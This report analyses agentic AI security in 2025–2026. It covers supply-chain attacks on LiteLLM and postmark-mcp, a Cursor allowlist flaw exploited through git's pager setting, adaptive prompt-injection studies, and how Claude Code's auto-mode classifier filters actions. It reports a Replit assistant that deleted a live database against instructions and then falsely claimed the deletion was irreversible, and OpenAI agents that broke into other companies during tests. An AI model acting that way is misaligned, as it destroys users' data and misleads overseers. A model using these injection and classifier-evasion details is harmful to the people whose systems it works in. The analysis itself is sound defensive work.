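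Anthropic's three incidents in 141,000 runs also don't establish how often agents cause breaches without an attacker. That figure would be too low if most of those runs had no internet access, and too high for office work, where users don't ask agents to break into systems.

The closest evidence from everyday use comes from Claude Code sessions in May and June 2026. Anthropic had a model grade them for serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, meaning harm comparable to deleting records from a live database. It found such harm in 6.3% of sessions where people approved actions by hand and 2.4% of those where the classifier did. The sessions came only from accounts that had agreed to share data, and Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged every one for review, so the percentages don't measure how often ordinary sessions go wrong. These sessions do show that agents have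 caused serious, unrequested damage in real work with their normal safeguards in place. To estimate how often this happens, Anthropic or another vendor would have to grade a random sample of all its sessions and publish the result.

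## Where recorded breaches have come from

OWASP's *State of Agentic AI Security and Governance 2.01*, published in June 2026, collects evidence of weaknesses in agents already in use. The 2025 edition described threats that seemed plausible. According to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production*, the 2026 edition lists published software flaws, vendors' warnings and breach reports for nearly every category of agent risk.

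Of the 53 agent projects that OWASP tracks, 28 are coding agents, partly because coding agents are so widely used. Help Net Security cites an analysis by the investment firm a16z that puts coding ahead of every other business use of AI by nearly a factor of ten. Coding agents are also attractive targets, because they run commands on machines that hold passwords and keys, and they often install code written by strangers. They are easy to study too, since many developers publish their agents' code and its flaws, whereas an invoice agent that a company built for itself would not appear in such a survey.

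The five projects with the most security advisories (public notices of a flaw) have 118 between them. Only 33 of these are for coding agents, 22 for Claude Code and 11 for Roo-Code. Almost half (57) are for n8n, a workflow automation platform that is closer to what the building-supplies company uses. The danger therefore extends beyond programmers, even if most of the well-known cases involve them.

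OWASP says prompt injection can contribute to six of the ten categories in its list of agent risks, but this count does not measure the share of breaches that injection has caused. Two of the best-known attacks of the past year, on users of LiteLLM and postmark-mcp, involved no planted instructions.

### The LiteLLM package

LiteLLM is a free Python library that lets a program use more than 100 language models through one interface. Dozens of agent frameworks, the ready-made software on which developers build agents, depend on it. On 24 March 2026 an attacker uploaded two infected versions to PyPI, the public site from which programmers download Python packages. This was a supply-chain attack, in which the attacker reaches victims through software they already trust:

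1. The attacker compromised Trivy, a free security scanner.
2. LiteLLM's automated build system always installed the newest Trivy, as JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim* explains. It therefore ran the malicious version, which stole its credentials.
3. The attacker used these credentials to upload the infected versions straight to PyPI, bypassing LiteLLM's own release process.
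4. On each victim's machine, the malware looked for passwords, cloud keys and other secrets, and sent them to an outside server.

One compromised version of LiteLLM ran its malware during installation, so victims didn't have to use the package. Many would not have chosen to install it either. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) warns that agent frameworks and MCP servers, which connect agents to tools, could have installed it automatically.

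Published accounts disagree on how many times the infected LiteLLM packages were downloaded. Help Net Security reports nearly 47,000 downloads in three hours, which seems to combine two separate counts. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* found 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes, the period FutureSearch believed the packages were available. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives more than 119,000 downloads in 2 hours and 32 minutes. PyPI's figures look more reliable because FutureSearch also recorded downloading a fresh infected copy about half an hour after the end of that 46-minute period. Neither figure measures the number of victims, since an automated build system may download the same package many times a day.

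#### The bot

Help Net Security also reports that the infected package installed an autonomous attack bot called hackerbot-claw. This appears to be a mistake, as LiteLLM and PyPI both describe malware that steals credentials. The bot did exist, and StepSecurity traced it to a GitHub account that described itself as a security research agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Between 21 February and 2 March 2026, it targeted at least seven code repositories and ran its own code in at least six. It got in through badly configured workflows, the automated jobs that GitHub runs when someone proposes a change.

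Trivy was the worst hit, according to SC Media, and is also the strongest link between the bot and LiteLLM. Datadog's *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traces the LiteLLM attack to a second compromise of Trivy on 19 March. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* attributes it to a group called TeamPCP, and Boost Security found matching taunts from that group in both places. Access left over from the bot's attack may have helped TeamPCP, but that would not mean an agent carried out the LiteLLM theft.

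The bot attacked an agent at least once, replacing the file that gives Claude Code its standing instructions in one repository with text meant to make it commit unauthorised changes. Heal Security reports that Claude Code detected this and refused. Elsewhere the bot exploited configuration errors, as a human attacker could have done, although perhaps not in so many places within ten days.

#### What needed an agent

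The LiteLLM theft would have worked just as well against conventional software, because it didn't depend on a model following instructions. The remedies PyPI recommends are also conventional. Developers can lock dependencies to versions they have already checked, or refuse any package version less than three days old. Either measure would have protected most victims, because PyPI removed the infected versions within three hours. But FutureSearch found that 88% of the 2,337 packages that depend directly on LiteLLM would have allowed an infected version to be installed.

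Agents mainly made the theft more valuable. If the invoice agent runs on a framework that includes LiteLLM, the thief gets the agent's keys to the mailbox, contract store and payment system, which is more than the old script's server would have held.

Agents may also have made the malware harder to recognise. A bug caused it to copy itself until the infected machine became overloaded. FutureSearch, one of the victims, first suspected that Claude Code had got stuck in a loop, and took about half an hour to identify the malware. People who are used to an agent behaving oddly may mistake an intruder's activity for the agent's. This is a single anecdote, and without the bug FutureSearch might have noticed nothing.

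### The postmark-mcp connector

In September 2025 a developer published postmark-mcp on npm, a site that hosts JavaScript packages. The connector let agents send email through Postmark, a service that sends email on behalf of companies. Koi, the security company that exposed it, reports that the developer had copied the code of Postmark's official connector and used the same name. The first fifteen versions worked as advertised. The sixteenth added one line that sent a blind copy of every email to an address the developer controlled.

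Cybersecurity Help's *First malicious MCP server discovered stealing emails via rogue Postmark-MCP package* dates the first release to 15 September and the malicious version to two days later, while Koi describes a tool that could gain users' trust over months before becoming malicious. If Cybersecurity Help's dates are right, the developer published fifteen clean versions in about two days, so a company learns little about a package's reliability by counting its releases.

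Koi estimates that about 300 organisations leaked a combined 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. It assumed that a fifth of the 1,500 weekly downloads led to active use and guessed how many emails each organisation sends. Koi, which sells products that detect such packages, calls the estimate a guess. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* puts total downloads at just over 1,643, so the number of organisations affected may have been much smaller.

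The extra line would have worked in any program that sends email. This attack was simpler than Invariant Labs' poisoned tool descriptions because the line was in the connector's code, which the model never needed to read. The attacker received a copy of the email even though the agent wrote to the right person and the connector reported success.

Least privilege would have helped only partly, because an email connector needs permission to send email. A rule on the company's mail server against blind copies to outside addresses would have stopped the theft, whether the sender was an agent or a script. But the agent gives a thief more useful information, because it discusses contract prices with suppliers, while the old invoice script might have sent only standard notices. Koi also warns that developers often install connectors without the security checks applied to other software. The package's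 developer deleted it from npm after Koi made contact, but this did not affect copies already installed.

### The Cursor flaw

The coding agent Cursor lets users keep an allowlist of commands that it can run without asking permission. Programmers often include git, a tool for tracking versions of code. In *The Agent Security Paradox*, Lisichkin (2026) showed how an attacker could exploit these allowlists through a flaw identified as CVE-2026-22708.

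The attack uses environment variables, which are settings that programs consult when they run. One of them tells git which program should display its output. Cursor's filter allowed the agent to change these settings without asking, even if the allowlist was empty. An attacker could exploit this as follows:

1. The agent reads a web page or document containing planted instructions.
2. Following them, the model requests a command that names the attacker's program as git's display program. Cursor runs the command without a prompt.
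3. The agent later uses git for something routine. The allowlist approves it automatically, and git starts the attacker's program.

If git were not on the allowlist, Cursor would ask the user to approve an ordinary git command. Even a careful user would probably approve it, because the approval prompt accurately shows the command but not the earlier change that made it dangerous. Lisichkin also found versions of the attack that needed no approval, so emptying the allowlist would not have made Cursor safe.

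This is the only one of the three cases that depended on an agent. The security firm Elttam had described the trick with environment variables in 2020, but it posed little threat then because an attacker first needed access to the victim's machine, and anyone with that access had easier ways to do harm. A script that uses git is vulnerable to the same altered setting, but an attacker can't make the script alter it by publishing a web page. An agent that follows instructions planted on a page can alter the setting for a remote attacker, who no longer needs prior access to the machine.

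Lisichkin's company, Pillar Security, reported the flaw in August 2025, and Cursor released a fix in January 2026. The flaw's public record, MITRE's *CVE-2026-22708* (2026), includes an entry from that January by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, which lists no known exploitation. The case is good evidence that such an attack is possible, but it isn't a recorded breach.

### Planted instructions on the public web

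Another way to judge the threat is to search for planted instructions. Google searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for known kinds of injection, and described the search in *AI threats in the wild*, an April 2026 post on its security blog. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that the archive collects two to three billion pages a month, and that the search covered blogs, forums and comment sections but not social media.

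Most of what Google found was harmless or crude. A daily.dev summary lists categories including helpful guidance for AI systems, attempts to influence search rankings, text meant to keep AI systems away, attempts to steal data, and destructive commands. Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* quotes Google's description of pages containing instructions for an AI assistant to delete every file on the user's machine. Google considered this unlikely to work and attributed most examples to individual website owners running experiments or playing pranks. None of the examples appeared to use the more advanced techniques that researchers have published.

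The number of malicious examples rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. One comparison over three months doesn't establish a trend, though the number would roughly triple in a year if it kept growing at that rate. An increase from 100 pages to 132 would also matter much less than one from 100,000 to 132,000, so judging the rise requires knowing the starting number.

The search could have missed the most dangerous examples. EchoLeak's email succeeded partly because it didn't resemble a known injection, and an attacker who wants one company's contracts would email that company rather than post on a public forum. Google's study therefore suggests that an agent browsing ordinary websites currently encounters few competent attacks, but it provides very little evidence about attacks sent to the building-supplies company's mailbox.

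### Breaches that agents started

The table compares the three outsider cases with two in which there was no outside attacker.

| Case | Who started it | How it worked | Did it depend on planted text? | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | A criminal group | Stolen publishing credentials | No | Over 119,000 downloads of malware, with an unknown number of victims |
| postmark-mcp | The connector's developer | One line of code | No | An unknown number of stolen emails |
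| Cursor flaw | Security researchers | An altered setting and a trusted command | Yes | None recorded |
| Hugging Face, 2026 | OpenAI's agents under test | Exposed credentials and software flaws | No, though messages between agents helped it spread | A break-in at another company |
| Replit, 2025 | A coding assistant at work | Access it already had | No | A deleted database |

In the Replit case, which Help Net Security cites from OWASP's report, a coding assistant deleted a live database after being told to change nothing. It then invented thousands of records and falsely claimed that the deletion was irreversible. OWASP argues that an attacker using prompt injection could have exploited the same permissions, so companies should not leave safety and security to separate teams. The argument is convincing for the deletion, which tighter permissions would have prevented whatever the cause.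 But permissions don't address the false claim. For that, the user needed a way to check the state of the database without relying on the assistant.

More such cases may be undisclosed. Willison highlighted a report by outside researchers Spencer Kitts, Thomas Larsen and Sydney Von Arx that OpenAI agents had attacked RubyGems, a site that distributes Ruby packages, in May 2026, two months before the Hugging Face breach. The researchers described the attack as undisclosed.

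The breaches that agents started are the best evidence that agents have created a new kind of risk, since a script would not have broken into Hugging Face unless someone had programmed it to. Most of these breaches happened during developers' own tests, but the Replit case is closer to what a customer might experience. Supply-chain attacks have affected far more machines, using methods that security teams already understood. A company deciding what to fix first could reasonably start by locking its software versions and reducing the number of keys its agent holds.

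Confirmed losses provide the least evidence for prompt injection as a cause, but it may be undercounted because a planted email in a private mailbox is much harder to find than an infected package that anyone can download. It is even harder to use these cases to test the claim that people stop checking what agents do, because the published accounts seldom record whether anyone reviewed the action or what they saw.

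### Why the counts can't be turned into rates

A breach rate needs the number of breaches and the number of agents that could have suffered one. Neither is known.

Whether a breach is disclosed depends on who is affected and whether they look for it. Anthropic found its three break-ins only by searching its own test records after OpenAI's announcement, and most companies keep no comparable records. Advisory counts also depend on how closely people look. n8n's 57 advisories might mean that its software is unusually weak, or that many people examine it and its developers report flaws promptly. A project with no advisories may not have been examined at all.

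Incident lists also mix attacks with demonstrations. OWASP (2025) cites EchoLeak, a demonstration by researchers, as one of the incidents behind its list of agent risks. Other entries involve criminals who used AI as a tool. OWASP's review of early 2026, as described by Claw Times, covers eight major incidents, including an attack on Mexican government agencies by people who used Claude to help them break in. That attack is not evidence about whether the agencies' own agents were safe. By contrast, the public index *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents* has more than 7,000 entries. The index and OWASP's review cover different periods, but much of the difference in size comes from what each counts as an incident.

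The number of agents in use is just as uncertain. Download counts include automated repeats, and many agents are idle on most days, as on the Pentagon's platform. Companies may not know which agents their staff are running. Help Net Security cites IBM data showing that only 37% of organisations have a policy for detecting AI tools that employees use without approval.

An insurer or a finance manager can't get a useful estimate of the breach rate from the existing lists, because the rate also depends on how many breaches go undisclosed and how many agents are in use. To take invented numbers, suppose that in one year researchers confirmed 20 breaches in which planted text had steered an agent. If victims disclosed half of all such breaches, there were 40, and if they disclosed 5%, there were 400. With between one million and ten million agents in use, the rate could be anywhere from 4 to 400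 breaches per million agents.

### What better reports would contain

Four facts about each breach would do most to show which of the four views explains it.

| Fact to record | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Whether the agent's permissions covered the harmful action, and whether the task needed them | How many breaches tighter access would have prevented |
| The text the model received before it acted, including emails, web pages and tool descriptions | Whether planted instructions steered it |
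| Whether a person approved the action, how long they took, and exactly what the prompt displayed | Whether the person stopped checking or had no chance of noticing |
| Whether the agent met an obstacle, and whether any outsider was involved | Whether the agent overstepped on its own |

Investigators should also ask whether a script with the same access would have suffered the same breach. It would have with LiteLLM and postmark-mcp, but not with the Cursor flaw unless the attacker already had some other way into the machine.

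New reporting laws may not produce this information, because a company can meet their deadlines without having kept the text its agent read. Help Net Security lists deadlines ranging from four hours for major incidents under DORA, the European Union's rules for financial firms, to 15 days under California's SB 53. Saving the text also carries risks, since it may contain customers' emails and confidential contracts. Companies would need to restrict access to it and delete it after a fixed period.

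Agent vendors are best placed to supply the missing totals, because they can see how many tasks their agents do and which tools they use. They could publish these numbers by type of access, separating agents that only read files from those that can send email or move money. Customers would have to report the breaches, because a vendor may see that its agent made a payment without learning that the invoice was forged.

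## Whether models can resist planted instructions

Incident records can't show how often planted text succeeds, so most of the evidence comes from tests where researchers deliberately attack agents. Results for the newest models are much better than a year ago. When Claude Opus 5 came out in July 2026, Anthropic's Boris Cherny called it "our least prompt injectable model yet" in a post that Willison (2026) quotes.

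People who expect better models to close the gap see such results as steady progress. Those who call the weakness structural, such as David C of the NCSC, doubt that any attack success rate above zero is safe when an attacker can keep trying. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, considers prevention impossible in the general case but thinks developers are getting much better at blocking specific cases. The remaining dispute is whether blocking specific cases can ever be enough to protect an agent with valuable access.

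### Defences inside and beside the model

The most direct defence is to train the model on attacks. A developer plants instructions in the emails and web pages that the model handles during training, and rewards the model for ignoring them and finishing the user's task. Google DeepMind (2025) used this method on Gemini 2.5. According to SecurityWeek, one automated attack in an email scenario succeeded 99.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 53.6% of the time against Gemini 2.5. Google DeepMind acknowledged that no model is completely immune and said it aims to make attacks harder and more expensive.

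Developers also train models to rank the sources of their instructions. The operator's standing instructions come first, then the user's request, and text returned by a tool counts only as information. If the model applies this ranking, the invoice agent can read a supplier's demand for a competitor's contract without treating it as an instruction.

But the ranking only helps if untrusted text can't get into a trusted position. Coding agents give high priority to instruction files that developers keep with their code. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026) reports that the company Forever Security found a malicious file of this kind on a customer's computer. In the company's tests, OpenAI's Codex agent obeyed the file in more than 90% of attempts. Claude Code was harder to fool, but it followed a different file, written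 by the researchers, about half the time. In both cases the attacker benefited from the priority the agent was designed to give such files.

A third kind of defence is a detector, a separate model that scans incoming text for planted instructions. Google uses such detectors alongside Gemini. Anthropic runs what it calls probes on the results of Claude's tools, and when a result looks like an attack, the software adds a warning before passing it to Claude. Claude Code's auto mode combines these probes with an action classifier that checks what the agent is about to do. Anthropic argues that an attack must then defeat two independent layers. The layers examine different things, but a planted request that looks like an ordinary part of the task could get past both.

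### Twelve defences and an adaptive attacker

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., October 2025) gave strong reasons to distrust the figures that developers of such defences had published. The researchers, who included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences, some against prompt injection and some against jailbreaking. Developers had originally reported attack success rates near zero for most of them, but the researchers' attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most.

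The difference was that they used adaptive attacks. Their software wrote a planted instruction, tried it on the defended model, scored the result, and used the score to write a better version. This loop beat every kind of defence they tried:

- **Wording:** One defence marks which text is trusted, and another repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Success rates were as low as 1% with fixed attacks and above 95% with adaptive ones.
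- **Training on attacks:** A model called MetaSecAlign had reported a 2% success rate. The adaptive attack raised it to 96%.
- **Detectors:** Three of the four detectors let through more than 90% of attacks, and the best let through 71%.
- **A hidden second run:** A defence called MELON repeats the agent's work without the user's request, to see whether the planted text alone triggers the same actions. The attack succeeded 76% of the time without knowledge of this trick and 95% with it.

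On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while human participants in an online competition collectively succeeded in all of them.

The detectors failed partly because many successful attacks looked like routine company notices. A detector strict enough to stop them would also block genuine messages, such as the ordinary supplier emails an invoice agent needs to do its job.

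Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers plenty of computing power and, in the detector tests, showed them the detector's confidence score, so their results don't mean that nine in ten attacks on working products succeeded in 2025. The study does show that a near-zero success rate for fixed attacks provided almost no evidence that a defense was secure. In December 2025, OpenAI admitted that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

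### Why fixed test sets overstate safety

A fixed test set contains attacks written before the test, often against older models. Developers can train on similar attacks, and the attacks can't change when they fail. Such a test therefore reveals little about how susceptible a system is, and Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* says the same of weak attacks in general.

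The benchmark *BrowseSafe++* (2026) measures the error for agents that browse the web. For each of 1,024 tasks, the researchers started with a fixed injection and revised it until it worked or they reached 64 attempts. They tested seven models this way, four of which appear here.

| Model | Success with the fixed injection | Success after revision |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 30.66% |
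| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 65.23% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 78.81% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 92.87% |

The models' ranking under fixed injections would also have misled a company choosing an agent. GPT-5.5 had the lowest rate of the seven, less than a quarter of Sonnet 5's, but when the attacker could revise the injections, its rate was more than double Sonnet 5's.

Much of the success against Sonnet 5 came from attacks that changed only the agent's answer to its user. These worked in about 41% of tasks, compared with 8% for attacks that had to change something in an application. A false answer can still cause harm, because a clerk who relies on the invoice agent's morning summary could approve a payment based on it.

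### Zero successes in 720 attempts

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test the versions of Claude Code and Codex available on 17 July 2026. Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios, which it had withheld from Anthropic, ten times each. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm outside the test, such as financial fraud or data theft.

None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 42 attempts (5.83%) succeeded in Codex's Auto-review mode and 137 (19.03%) in its Full Access mode.

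The true success rate of attacks on one Claude model could be above zero even though all 720 attempts failed. If the attempts are independent and each has a probability p of succeeding, the chance of seeing no successes is (1 − p)^720, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.42%. The test would therefore rule out any success rate above roughly 0.4% with 95% confidence.

But ten attempts at one scenario are not ten independent trials, because a model that recognises an attack once will probably recognise it again. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported older success rates of 4.7% for a single strong attack and 63% for an attacker with 100 attempts. The second figure would have been 99% if the attempts had been independent. Some attacks evidently fail however often the attacker repeats them, while others are quite likely to work.

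The cautious approach is to count each scenario once. Zero successes in 72 scenarios gives an upper bound of about 4%, ten times higher. At that rate, an attacker would need 17 distinct methods for an even chance that at least one works, compared with about 167 at the lower of the two bounds. Testing three Claude models doesn't reduce the 4% bound much, because the models are related and faced the same 72 scenarios. Both bounds apply only to attacks like those tested.

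The result is weak evidence about auto mode itself, because the models resisted almost every attack without it, leaving it almost nothing to stop. With permission checks and additional safeguards off, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was 0.09%. If that average covers the same three models, it amounts to two successes in 2,160 attempts.

Trajectory Labs had also optimised the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic presents this as fair because all the tested models faced unfamiliar attacks. That is reasonable for comparing models. Attacks developed on one Claude model might be expected to work best on other Claude models, so GPT-5.6 Sol's worse result is more striking. But a serious attacker would develop attacks against the current version. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) cites evidence that attacks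 often fail to transfer between open-source and frontier models, so a model that resists a transferred attack can still be vulnerable to a tailored one.

Anthropic paid for this test and sells the winning product. Using an outside company and unseen scenarios reduces the risk of bias, but Anthropic still decided what to commission and publish. Trajectory Labs connected both agents to its own browser tools, so the test did not cover the safeguards in the vendors' browser extensions. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review soon afterwards, which Anthropic acknowledges could change the results.

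### Attacks without a planted order

Willison responded on 8 August 2026 that he would love to believe Anthropic had solved the problem for users of Claude Code, but wanted more independent confirmation. He gave the example of a software package whose instructions include a routine setup step before running its tests. That step installs a second package, which steals data. He couldn't see how any version of auto mode would prevent this, because developers follow such instructions every day.

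*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, a survey by Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026), separates indirect prompt injection from "malicious data injection", in which the attacker supplies harmful material that isn't an instruction, such as a bad software package or a false value for a payment. Willison's example combines the two, since the written instruction looks legitimate and the harm is in the package it names.

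Later that month Johann Rehberger, who had earlier planted false memories in Gemini, reported an attack on Claude Code in auto mode that worked about 80% of the time. Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, explains that the agent ran code without detecting that it would load a malicious file. In a few runs Claude detected the malicious program and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the command. Willison later accepted a reader's point that this wasn't classic prompt injection, because the model never followed instructions from the website. Constantin (2026), in *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page*, reports that Anthropic responded that the behaviour was as designed.

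Rehberger's result is therefore consistent with the zero in 720, but it makes that figure much less useful to a customer. The figure is also much less useful to the building-supplies company, because a forged invoice with a plausible price and a false account number needs no planted instruction. A model that resisted every planted instruction could still prepare the payment. Both Willison and Rehberger conclude that users should limit what an agent can access.

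### What the newest tests found

Anthropic's system card for Opus 5, which reports the model's test results, includes a benchmark that Anthropic built with the security company Gray Swan, government institutes and other developers. The benchmark grew out of a public competition described by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) and uses 1,130 attacks that had worked well across several models. An attacker with 15 attempts had a 2.0% chance of success against Opus 5, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8 and 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

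Anthropic also tested Opus 5 on coding tasks with Shade, an automated attacker made by Gray Swan. Shade had practised on earlier models and made 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. Without added safeguards, 0.56% of the attempts succeeded, but at least one succeeded in 13 scenarios. With probes added as a safeguard, attacks still succeeded in four scenarios. Anthropic points out that real attackers seldom get so many attempts, since they don't know the details of the target and repeated failures may attract attention. These limits would hinder someone sending 200 suspicious invoices to one company, but would matter less to an attacker who had already practised in private.

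The browser results, which prompted The Decoder's optimistic headline, are better evidence for auto mode than the Trajectory Labs test. Professional attackers had ten attempts in each of 129 scenarios. Without safeguards, they succeeded in 11 scenarios against Opus 5 and 71 against Claude Mythos 5. With auto mode on, they succeeded in none against either model, though zero in 129 is still consistent with a true success rate as high as about 2.3%. Anthropic ran this test itself, and by its description the attackers refined their methods against the model, not specifically against auto mode.

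Without safeguards, attackers succeeded in 71 scenarios against Mythos 5 and nine against Sonnet 5, even though Mythos 5 is the more powerful model. Greater ability evidently doesn't automatically make a model more resistant to planted instructions.

Attackers can use better models too. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, a November report from Google DeepMind, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) set 16 cooperating agents to attack each of seven models. The agents shared notes and had up to 320 attempts at each of 100 scenarios. Their goal was to make the target take one harmless action unrelated to its task, such as logging a blood-pressure reading while booking a tutor. Because the action is harmless, training to refuse harmful requests doesn't help the target, and the test measures whether it obeys the wrong source.

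When attacking agents ran on one of three older Gemini models, Google's new Gemini 4 Argon resisted them in every scenario for 150 attempts. When the attackers ran on Argon itself, they succeeded against it in 13% of scenarios within 150 attempts and 34% within 320. Attacks on three open-weight models, which anyone can download, succeeded in 99% of scenarios. Kurakin and colleagues found that Argon, as an attacker, was better at making the unwanted action look like a necessary part of the user's task.

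Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted 73% of attacks by agents running on the same model but only 34% of those by agents running on Argon. A good test result can therefore become outdated as attackers improve, even if the product stays the same. But Argon resisted 87% of attacks by agents running on Argon, the highest rate among the four Gemini models when each was attacked by agents running on the same model. On this measure, which counts 150 attempts, Google's defences have so far more than kept up with stronger attackers.

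Attackers also learn from one target to the next. When attacking agents running on Argon could save successful methods and reuse them in later scenarios, Gemini 3.8 Flash's resistance fell from 35% to 5%. This is another reason to doubt estimates that treat attacks as independent.

The Google DeepMind report is a limited guide to ordinary use. The researchers switched off the defences outside the Gemini models and didn't test Claude or GPT models as targets. A model that can be led into logging a blood-pressure reading might still refuse to send out a confidential contract. In a smaller test with Google's external defences on, the attackers succeeded in six of 80 scenarios within 25 attempts, but that test used the older Gemini 3.6 Flash.

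The table gives the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in a scenario. The scenarios and attackers differ, so readers can't use it to rank the models.

| Test | Target and safeguards | Attempts allowed | Scenarios in which an attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark | Claude Opus 5, none added | 15 | 2.0% |
| Gray Swan benchmark | GPT-5.6 Sol, as publicly available | 15 | 20.0% |
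| Anthropic, coding | Claude Opus 5, with probes | 200 | 10% |
| Anthropic, browser | Claude Opus 5, auto mode | 10 | 0% |
| *BrowseSafe++* | Claude Sonnet 5 | 64 | 30.7% |
| Kurakin and colleagues | Gemini 4 Argon, outside defences off | 320 | 34% |

Comparable figures are scarce because developers report different things. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 covered only attacks that OpenAI already knew about and that came through connectors to other services. Using one attacker on every model doesn't fully solve this. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) warns against direct comparisons based on Shade because Gray Swan trained that attacker against Claude models.

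### A test that could settle the matter

No experiment can prove that a model will resist every planted instruction. Nasr and colleagues point out that when a defence passes a test, this shows only that the test failed to break it. But a good enough test could show whether attacking a well-defended agent takes more resources than it is worth.

An independent body would have to choose the attackers and pay for the test. The attackers would know how the defences work and could practise on the current version of the complete product, with every safeguard on. They would need months and a stated budget, and should include people and automated swarms. Their goals should cover false answers and malicious data as well as planted orders, since a customer loses the same money in each case. The testers would also have to measure how much legitimate work the agent completes, because an agent could be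 secure but useless if it refused every unusual email.

The number of distinct scenarios matters more than the number of attempts. To show with 95% confidence that an attacker succeeds in fewer than one scenario in 1,000, testers would need about 3,000 different scenarios, more than 40 times as many as Trajectory Labs used, with no successful attacks. They would also have to repeat the test when a more capable attacking model appeared. Gray Swan's planned quarterly competitions, with new scenarios and models, would provide some of this testing. The public bug bounty that Anthropic was still setting up for Opus 5 in July, in which outsiders attack the live model for rewards, would also provide some.

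If well-funded attackers failed for a year against successive versions, people who call the weakness structural would have to concede that it had stopped mattering much in practice. Vendors could no longer present the problem as nearly solved if attackers broke each version within days. More likely, attacks will succeed at a measurable price. If a successful attack on the invoice agent cost £20,000 to develop, the finance manager could compare that with the value of the contracts and payments the agent can access, remembering that the attacker might reuse the method on a hundred other companies.

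## Whether human approval stops dangerous actions

If some planted instructions will get past any model, something else has to stop the resulting actions. In Claude Code, that safeguard was a person answering permission prompts until August 2026, when Anthropic began making auto mode the default and having its action classifier make most of these decisions. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that by 12 November, interactive sessions started in auto mode on every plan. Anthropic justified the change partly with an experiment on more than a thousand people.

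### One dangerous prompt per session

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company and gave them coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm because the underlying command had not changed.

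Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command, while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts, while the classifier's block rate stayed the same. Fatigue and habit would explain the decline, as research on complacency predicts, but testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been quicker to approve commands from the start.

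Anthropic reported that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved and allowed six that testers refused. The other figures can be calculated by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Using both human review and the classifier would have stopped 943 dangerous commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone. The testers caught only six of the 116 commands the classifier missed. They would have caught about 16 if they had spotted these as often as they spotted dangerous commands in general. The commands that got past the classifier were apparently harder for people too, so a company can't treat the two as independent barriers. The combined figure also depends on people reviewing as carefully with a classifier as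 without one, and they might well relax.

Still, a careful reviewer could have caught many of those 116 misses. The study measured how well these testers reviewed prompts, and people may be able to do much better. The code wasn't theirs and a mistake wouldn't have harmed them, so a programmer whose own database is at risk might look harder. On the other hand, the commands were clearly dangerous, and a competent attacker would use one that looked routine.

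Anthropic sells the classifier and paid for the study. It also did not publish how many harmless commands each side refused, which matters because an approver who refused everything would score 100%. But these problems seem unlikely to explain the whole gap between 13.6% and 89%.

### How auto mode decides

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a series of filters:

1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, go ahead without review. So do actions that the user has already allowed, unless the permission is so broad that it would cover almost any command.
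2. Edits to files inside the project folder also go ahead, because the user can inspect and undo them later.
3. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and calls to outside tools. A quick first pass gives a yes or no and leans towards blocking.
4. If the first pass flags the action, a second pass reasons about it at more length and may clear it.
5. If the second pass also objects, the software blocks the action and gives the agent the reason. The agent then looks for a safer route or asks the user.

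The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. The software removes the agent's own explanations, so a hijacked agent can't use them to influence the classifier as it might influence a clerk. It also removes tool outputs, so a planted email never reaches the classifier directly. As a result, however, the classifier can't check where a detail came from. If the invoice agent had a classifier like this and proposed a payment to a new account, the classifier couldn't determine whether the account number came from the supplier list or a forged notice.

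If the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code stops and goes back to asking the user for approval. If no user is present, the process ends. The classifier should never approve certain actions, such as sending secrets to an outside address. A user who wants to take such an action has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

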